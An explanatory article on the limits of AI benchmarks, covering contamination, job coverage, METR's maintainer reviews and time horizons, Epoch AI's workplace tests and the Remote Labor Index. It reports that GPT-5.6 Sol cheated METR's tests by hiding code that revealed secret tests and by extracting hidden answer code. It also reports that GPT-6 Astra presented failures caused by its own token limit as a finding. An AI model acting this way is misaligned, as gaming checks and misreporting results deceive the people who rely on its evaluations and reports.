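Developers can look for contamination by searching the training data for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on training models to use the command line, reports a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from a dozen groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K and the AIME. The researchers looked for identical stretches of text, then near-duplicates, and finally tasks with the same meaning in different words. The last step is the hardest, because someone has to decide how similar two tasks can be before one gives away the answer to the other.

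Outsiders usually can't run this search because they don't have the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, examined the practices behind 30 models. The developers of only nine gave the public a way to learn how far the training data overlapped with the tests. They released the training data for four models and published their method and overlap statistics for the other five.

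Without the training data, researchers have to rely on how the model behaves. One sign that a model has seen the test is a lower score on new items of the same kind, as with GSM8K. Another is that it can recite the test. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description and official fix for each SWE-bench Verified task, and 15 turns to try to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal the details. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked the most striking cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce at least some of the tasks or fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new rule for valid usernames from the official fix, with the correct line numbers.

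Benchmark makers can prepare for this by putting a canary string, a sequence of characters that would not appear anywhere else, in their files. Developers can filter out any document that contains it, and a model that can reproduce the string was almost certainly trained on the files. Bean and colleagues also recommend keeping some items secret so researchers can compare scores on the public and private parts.

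Reciting a task proves that a model has seen it, but doesn't show how much seeing it raised the model's score, because the model might have been able to write the fix anyway. A model that doesn't recite the task may still have learned something useful from the page it appeared on.

The best evidence that exposure affected SWE-bench Verified scores comes from 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved but OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a tool for building websites, and its tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this setting around version 4.1, and its solution included it. The developers who wrote the original fix could not have looked this up, because the release notes were describing their change. If exposure explains all 31 passes, it added 6.2 percentage points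 to the model's score, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

Faulty tests increase the effect of contamination on scores. When a test accepts only the original function name, remembering the original code helps a model pass more than knowing how to fix the bug does. A model that is worse at programming but remembers Django's code better could therefore score higher.

### Jobs that no benchmark covers

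A benchmark with sound tasks and no contamination still covers only the work its makers chose. In *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026), Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, tried to measure how much of that economy existing benchmarks cover. It used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. A language model matched each prompt in 29 benchmarks to the O*NET tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if it matched at least five prompts.

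By that standard the benchmarks covered 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, spread over 208 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Computer and mathematical jobs had the best coverage, at 29 of 36 occupations, compared with 12 of 89 for healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 for education and libraries. Even within the same office, the benchmarks covered many of the tasks that lawyers do but hardly any that legal secretaries do, although AI could affect both jobs to a similar degree.

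Mercor sells data and evaluations to the leading AI laboratories, as its page *Frontier data for frontier AI* explains, so it profits if they decide they need more benchmarks. Its method also tends to make the gap look larger than it is. Mercor excluded benchmarks that only ask questions or that models already do very well on. It also limited the number from each job family, which removed many tests of software engineering. Mercor calls the results provisional and acknowledges that any incomplete list of benchmarks will understate coverage. Much of the uncovered 90% must also be physical work, such as roofing, which nobody would expect a language model to do.

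In other ways the map overstates how well benchmarks cover job tasks. Five prompts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model succeeded on four of the five, its true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. O*NET's list of tasks is also incomplete. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Stanford project that interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in the database. If a task isn't in O*NET, the map can't show that it lacks a benchmark.

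Matching a prompt to a task is also weak evidence that the prompt presents the work as a professional would receive it. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, found that the tasks in three recent benchmarks of professional work were well defined and relatively self-contained. Five prompts that each supply all the terms and ask for a contract would count as covering contract drafting, even if the hardest part of a lawyer's work is finding out what the client wants.

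### Which scores reach the public

*GardenBench* (2026), a paper proposing a simple daily test of language models, points out that companies launching a model can publish only its good benchmark scores. It also notes that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than the developers reported. A difference in harness could account for some of these gaps.

Choosing which scores to publish can mislead readers even when every score is accurate. Suppose two companies test equally good models on 20 benchmarks, and luck decides which model scores higher on each. Each model will win about ten. If both companies publish only their wins, each company's launch table will show its own model ahead on every benchmark listed.

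One defence against cherry-picking is to look only at benchmarks that several companies report. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) chose which tests to check by pooling the benchmarks in five companies' launch reports and keeping those that appeared in at least two. This filters out a test that a single company picked because it was flattering, but it doesn't help when a group of companies avoids a test on which all their models do badly.

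A company that drops a benchmark is also choosing which results to publish. OpenAI had good reasons to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, and it published them with examples that others can check. When a company stops reporting a familiar benchmark without explanation, readers can't tell whether it did so because the test was flawed or because its model scored poorly.

### When rankings hold up

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, accepts nearly all the usual complaints about them. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks still helped machine learning advance so quickly because they ranked models reliably, even though the scores themselves were never reliable.

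Most of his evidence comes from programs that recognise images. In the 2010s researchers competed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and often tried out ideas first on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Popular models rank in largely the same order on both, and models that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on other image collections too. Researchers later built ImageNot, a collection the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But accuracy changed from one collection to another, even when the collections were similar.

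A benchmark can rank models correctly even when its scores are wrong. If overly strict tests reject one in ten good fixes from every model, all the scores are too low but the order stays the same. This is only true if the faults affect all models about equally.

That is much less certain for language models. The designs in the ImageNot comparison all learned from the same pictures, whereas each language model learns from its own mixture of text, which the developer often keeps secret. Some developers include a lot of material that resembles the tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this practice from contamination and don't regard it as cheating, because the model never sees the test items. It can still make one model look better than another. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed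 for the exam.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by giving every model the same preparation. They took 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and trained each model on practice items for a benchmark before testing it. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without the extra training, the average tau was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With it, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

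Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, show that preparation can have a large effect on benchmark scores. They compared a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with versions that had received further training in reasoning and scored about 27 percentage points higher on average in the published results. They then trained every model briefly, first on one solved example and then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, they rewarded each model for giving whichever answer it gave most often. The gap then almost disappeared, although a version that had learned from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept some of its lead.

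Wang and Heckel checked whether training models on the test questions, without the answers, amounted to contamination. They split a set of maths problems in half and trained the models on one half only. The models did almost as well on the other half, so most of the 27 points seem to have come from familiarity with this kind of task. Someone who wants to use one of these models for such tasks straight away still has a reason to prefer the version already familiar with them.

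The main drawback of equal preparation as a remedy is that it changes what the test measures. As Zhang explains in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026), ordinary testing shows which model works best as it is, while testing after training shows which one adapts best. The second result is useful to a company that plans to train a model on its own data, but most people use models as they come. The method is also expensive. The study of 61 models required 1,464 separately trained versions, and the largest of the original models were far smaller than those the leading laboratories sell.

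Equal preparation might also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical paper from 2026, treats a public ranking as a game between developers who can each train for the test. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer could gain by changing its strategy alone. If the organisers train every model before the test, under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the ranking matches the models' underlying quality.

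Hardt's argument supports using benchmarks to compare models that were about equally prepared, but not to judge what any of them can do. The software manager could reasonably pick the model that comes first on several bug-fixing tests, but all the models tested might be bad at maintaining software.

Even the comparison may not apply to open-ended work. The 24 benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice tests, and all have answer keys. Two such tests could rank models in the same order because both measure skill at answering well-defined questions. The top model on both could still plan a worse questionnaire pilot than the model in fifth place.

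## Does code that passes its tests meet the standard of real projects?

The software manager assumed that edits that pass the automated tests fix the bugs. The evaluator METR has checked this assumption by having people judge such edits as a real project would. Only the standard of success changes, so harder tasks or a different harness can't explain a lower success rate.

To change an open-source project, a programmer submits a proposed set of edits, called a pull request. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official code. Because they have to read and update that code for years, they may turn down a working fix that is needlessly long, lacks documentation or ignores the project's conventions.

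### A pilot with 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes a pilot with 18 real tasks from two large projects. One task asked for a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR gave the tasks to an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and ran the original developers' tests, which the agent never saw, on its code. The code passed 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

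METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, and none could be merged as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests for the new code, three had poor documentation, and three broke the project's formatting rules. In one of the four, the main function was wrong despite passing every test.

The 0% may understate how useful the agent's code is. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each of the four submissions, roughly a third of the time the original developers took to do a task from scratch, so starting from the agent's draft could save time. METR calls these estimates very rough, and its staff made them without help from the projects' developers. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, which a small company's internal tools might not need.

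METR had already estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do about half of the hour-long tasks in METR's own benchmark. A 38% success rate on real tasks averaging 1.3 hours is close to that. Moving from benchmark tasks to real projects therefore seems to have lowered the model's success rate only a little when the work was graded by tests. The rate fell sharply only when people applied the projects' full standard.

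### Asking the maintainers

Four passing submissions are too few to support a general conclusion, and METR's staff don't run these projects. In March 2026 METR published a larger study with four active maintainers as reviewers. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator), and one on pytest (a testing tool). These three projects supply 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark that OpenAI later audited.

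The maintainers reviewed 296 patches (sets of edits) by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They knew that people had written some of the other patches they reviewed, but not which ones, though they may have guessed from the style. They worked in GitHub, where they normally review code, and decided whether to accept each patch or request changes. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the standard easier to meet than in a real review.

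METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Most of the disagreement was about finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to acceptable. Still, an accurate reviewer would have accepted nearly all of the human patches, so some rejections of AI patches must also reflect the reviewers' taste or the artificial setting.

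To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The score from the automated tests needs no adjustment because every human patch passes them.

This calculation is exactly right if maintainers reject 32% of good patches at random and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad patches, the adjusted score is too high. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are already part of the projects, and accepted them for that reason. The baseline would then be too high and the models' adjusted scores too low.

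On average, the automated test score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' adjusted score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers accepted patches for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

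The baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's calculations leave out. But even if the true baseline were 55%, the adjusted score would be about 41%, still well below 58%. The gap also appeared in each of the three projects, ranging from about 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

METR also tried counting a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, even if they rejected it. The scores were again roughly half of those from the tests, so fussiness about the last few details can't account for most of the difference.

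METR had to assume that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, though OpenAI's audits have since shown that some of the benchmark's tests fail good patches. METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid fix for only one issue. Correcting for this error rate barely changed the results. But METR did not choose the patches at random, so unfair tests could be more common than this check suggests.

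### Why maintainers said no

Maintainers gave a main reason for each patch they rejected. The mildest was poor code quality, which covers code that is too long or doesn't follow the project's standards. Other reasons were that the patch broke another part of the program or didn't properly fix the bug.

These reasons affect the manager's argument differently. If a patch passes the tests but leaves the bug in place, the score overstates even how many bugs the AI fixed. The benchmark correctly counts a patch that fixes the bug in ugly code, but it is a mistake to read the score as a measure of finished work.

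The reasons for rejection also show progress that is mostly not reflected in the test scores. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches failed only on code quality where the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

Forecasters need to know whether the gap is growing, and METR considers its evidence for growth weak. Test scores rose faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate by 9.6 percentage points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite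 direction. The study can't settle the question with five models, one of them unusual.

### What the agents might do with feedback

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and got no feedback from a reviewer. Human developers usually revise a pull request after getting comments, so it would be unfair to compare the agents' first drafts with merged human work. METR thinks better instructions would probably fix many of the problems with code quality and project standards. That seems likely when a patch ignores a naming convention, which the instructions could state, but it is less clear when a patch doesn't fix the bug, because the agent may need a reviewer to show it what it missed.

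METR suggests comparing how long people and agents take to reach a finished patch, including reviews and revisions. A manager would learn more from that than from the share of first drafts that maintainers accept, since a company can tolerate a mediocre first draft if a good second one arrives in five minutes. But each round of revision also takes a reviewer's time, which the automated score doesn't count.

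The study covers one harness and part of one benchmark. The issues were old, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a new pull request. The original human patches were also small, changing about 17 lines on average compared with more than 500 in METR's pilot, and a longer patch gives a maintainer more to object to.

The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, which may write cleaner code as well as pass more tests. The 24-point gap was measured on models from 2024 and 2025, so it can't simply be subtracted from the score of a model released in late 2026. But the reason for the gap still applies, because tests written for one old fix check only part of what a maintainer cares about.

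### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress on software tasks, also depends on automated marking. It is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, contractors first do most of the tasks themselves. They are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to each task, so METR compares them to new hires rather than people who already know a project. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

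P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human expert, P(t) is the model's chance of success, T₅₀ is the time horizon, where that chance is one half, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It may therefore be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail at a user's particular two-hour task, and the horizon can't show which.

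In its March study, METR also calculated horizons from the SWE-bench results, judging success once by the automated tests and once by the maintainers' decisions.

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
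| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The ratios are large partly because of the curve's shape. If β is 0.5, success falls so slowly with task length that a stricter standard lowering the success rate from 50% to 33% cuts the horizon to a quarter. METR warns that the estimates are unstable because most issues in the benchmark take similar amounts of time and the curve has to extend beyond them. It trusts the finding that automated tests give much longer horizons, but not any difference between the two columns' growth rates.

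The ranking also changes, with GPT-5 second by the tests and joint last by the maintainers' decisions. Hardt's defence of benchmark rankings depends on a benchmark's faults affecting all models about equally. They don't when the tests ignore code quality and one model writes much worse code than the others. The estimates are too noisy to establish GPT-5's exact place, but they fit the reasons the maintainers gave for rejecting its patches.

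### How long the horizon is now

Time horizons grew quickly in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a forecaster, gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The forecaster had expected the best horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and did not take the 12-hour figure literally.

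METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Only five of the 228 in its set took people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and in May METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Long tasks are expensive to create because someone has to spend days doing each one to time it. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the others.

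Cheating made one model's time horizon almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A maintainer would have no use for a patch that passes its tests by such methods, but automated testing counts it as a success unless someone examines how the model produced it.

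Statisticians and other outsiders have also reanalysed METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were less stable. If METR's human times were all wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would make the horizons 28 to 47% longer.

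Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes, and difficulty rose steadily after that. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

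METR published a new version in November, with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. METR titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

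### Messier work

The tasks used to measure METR's time horizon have complete instructions and results that a program can check. METR describes most paid work as messier, because it involves other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks even within the set used in METR's original 2025 paper.

Critics conclude that the horizon is badly misleading about real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. The OpenAI figures come from *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's report on how coding agents are changing its research. Naam calculates that, for the same models, METR's measure implies an 80% success rate on tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figures do, and 41 times as long as Google's do. He puts the best METR-style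 horizon in early September at 26.7 hours and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would therefore be about 12 minutes.

Naam did not have METR measurements for these models, so he estimated their horizons from Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores. His estimate of 26.7 hours also falls in the range where METR considered its own measurements unreliable. He also discusses the objection that some of the tasks people gave the models may have been impossible. If a quarter of the tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect model would never reach the 80% standard. Correcting for these problems could shrink the 33-fold gap considerably, but METR's own maintainers produced a gap of about six times for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on small, clearly described bugs.

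METR agrees with much of this criticism. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. But it argues that the trend matters more than the level, and in other fields it has found different horizons but similar exponential growth. If messy work follows the same pattern, a horizon 33 times shorter is about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the latest growth rate.

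The dispute therefore depends on whether horizons for messy work are growing as fast. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure rose far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. That is only four months of data from one company, and METR's comparison of tests with maintainers was too noisy to help answer the question. One reason to expect slower growth is that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, works best when a program can check the result. But METR pointed out in its pilot that models acting as judges might eventually supply the reward for messier work, if they grade it well enough.

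The open-ended tasks in the November update test such work more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Designing an evaluation is open-ended in much the same way as planning the questionnaire pilot. The result comes from one task and one organisation's staff, but those staff would have used a good evaluation if a model had produced one.

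## What happens when AI is given whole pieces of real work?

METR's staff judged model-designed evaluations by whether they would use them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, applied the same standard to AI agents doing work from his own job in February 2026. He picked three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each one, and counted a task as done only if he would use the result.

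Ho first asked for a copy of an interactive web page for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built a working page, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote a newsletter article about a survey whose results Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback, about forty comments in all, so many small errors remained that Ho would rather have rewritten the article from scratch. The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and its newsletter platform, which takes Ho about two hours of dull work. Claude had trouble copying and pasting the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to the newsletter but made up the footnotes.

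The agents did worst on the task that takes a person the least skill. Someone who knew only their scores on hard maths and coding problems would probably have predicted the opposite. Ho put the chance of success by the end of 2026 at 5% for the article and 10% for each of the other two tasks, and he expected the chance for all three to reach 50% by early 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job then, because these tasks weren't the hardest parts of it and he could spend his time on other parts.

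### Eleven tasks for a new hire

Epoch AI ran a larger version in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of its own work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would have. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

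In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI models' work against rubrics that listed what Epoch AI expects of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back for revision on every task.

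The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's graphics, but it put so much information into its chart that the main point was hard to see. A designer at Epoch AI made a clean, simple chart for the same task. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

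Two of the five areas, data tools and short reports, resemble tasks Ho tried in February. The tasks weren't identical, but the October results fit the low odds he gave for 2026.

### Why 65% of the points is not 65% of the job

GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment that tested other AI models. It limited the number of tokens (pieces of words) each model could use, but set the limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own limit had caused them.

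A report like this could still earn most of the points on a rubric. If the question was clear, the code ran, and the averages were correct, it might lose points only for the token limit and the conclusion. But the conclusion is the reason for running a pilot. A manager who believed it might drop a good model, and would have been better off without the report.

The points a model earns may also come from the easier parts of a task. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. If the missing 35% is the hard part, a person who takes over the draft may still have most of the work to do. In the extreme case of Ho's newsletter article, he judged it quicker to start again.

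A model's average rubric score can be much higher than the share of tasks it finishes. Suppose a rubric has ten items and a model meets each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. It would meet all ten, and so finish the task, with probability *p*¹⁰. That is about 35% of tasks at 90% per item, and about 1% at 65% per item. In practice, failures tend to occur together in the same tasks, so a model will finish more tasks than this formula predicts, but the gap can still be large.

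Other tests of office work show the same gap. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* describes a benchmark of 36 sales tasks from the software vendor Rox. Most leading models averaged 85 to 91%, but the leading systems fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, with an average score of 77.4% and a pass rate of 45.9%.

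A pass rate near one half on Agents' Last Exam is much better than any result in Epoch AI's test, although some of the models are the same or similar. Agents' Last Exam uses tasks with verifiable outcomes, which models also did best on in Epoch AI's test. Its ranking also reflects differences between harnesses, because Gemini ran in ALE-Claw, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. The top six entries are within six tasks of each other out of 122, so a different harness could easily change their order.

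The MIT study that Fortune covered and Epoch AI both reported a figure of 65%, but for different measures. In the MIT study, it was the share of tasks that got a 7 out of 9, which meant that the work was useful without edits. At Epoch AI, it was the share of requirements that the best models met, and none of the work was usable without edits.

### The retest in November

Hong tested six models in November, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard for an employee. Those two models led Epoch AI's own index of combined benchmark scores at the time. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's announcement that month, included a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Hong's finding and OpenAI's claim could both be right, because a chart that would pass in many offices can still break Epoch AI's rules about how its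 charts should look. A new employee there would have to learn those rules too.

Epoch AI had already removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. The company now partly automates this step in its daily work, which is good evidence of progress because it relies on the result. But if testers remove each task that AI learns to do, the scores can fail to show this progress, because models can keep failing every remaining task while they take over more and more of the job.

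### Two hundred and forty freelance projects

Epoch AI judged work by its own needs, whereas the Remote Labor Index is meant to represent a whole market. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers, created the index. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them an average of $41 for samples of past work. After removing unsuitable projects and adding some from elsewhere, they had 240 projects.

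Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and the result the professional delivered. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, along with realistic pictures of the ring in two colours of gold. Others ask for an animated advertisement for a tree care company or a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200. A few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

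Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could satisfy the rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They switched to an overall judgement of whether the AI's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, so that a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

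The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was to be expected because nearly every project failed. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree on about 94% of them.

In October 2025 Manus, the best of six agents, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Evaluators' most common complaint was poor quality, at 46%, but they also often rejected work for more basic reasons. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, writing, data collection and simple web graphics. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 in fees, just over 1% of the total, so it had mostly succeeded on lower-paid work.

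The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent that completed all 240 projects could therefore still be a poor freelancer. The projects are open-ended in that they have many acceptable results and no answer key. But the freelancers supplied enough information to complete each one without asking questions, so the agent never has to find out what the client wants, as the planner of the questionnaire pilot does.

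### From 2.5% to 15.8%

By February 2026 the best rate was 4.17%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* then reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 figure, which corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects, is a revision of the 16.1% the Center first announced. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could score only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6%.

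With 240 projects, a result of 15.8% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the rise from 2.5% is far too large to be chance. The five-project difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be chance. Anthropic has replaced Fable 5 twice since then, and its newer models may well do better.

As the models improved, the agents were also given more time and software. Brand and Burnham report that the projects had taken people 29 hours on average, but the developers' own harnesses used in the first evaluations allowed one hour in total and included little of the relevant software. The Center and Scale AI later added software and extended the time limit considerably, but Claude Opus 4.5 still completed only 4% of the projects.

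For the three newer models, the Center changed the harness again. It used Claude Code and Codex, coding agents that programmers use every day, and added a tool for clicking and typing in graphical programs. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent them back for more work until it accepted them or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

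The rise from 4.17% to 15.8% therefore has at least two causes. The Center doesn't report running Opus 4.6 in the new harness, which would show how much the harness contributed. The closest available comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which both used Claude Code with the same desktop and the same kind of critic. Even if the new harness explains the entire increase from 4.17% to 8.3%, the rate nearly doubled again from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. The better model probably explains most of that second increase. The larger budget could explain some of it, but probably not much, because the Center set the limits so that most projects would finish before reaching them.

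A client who hires an agent gets the model and the harness together and has no reason to separate them. The distinction matters more to a forecaster. Anyone who extends the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% into 2027 is assuming that harnesses will keep improving as fast as they did in early 2026, even though removing the one-hour limit was a one-time change.

If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 allowed on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with the professionals' average of $633. The actual cost was lower because most projects stayed under the limit. But the client would have to look through about six deliverables to find one worth keeping, and some of the bad ones are hard to spot. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a misshapen block.

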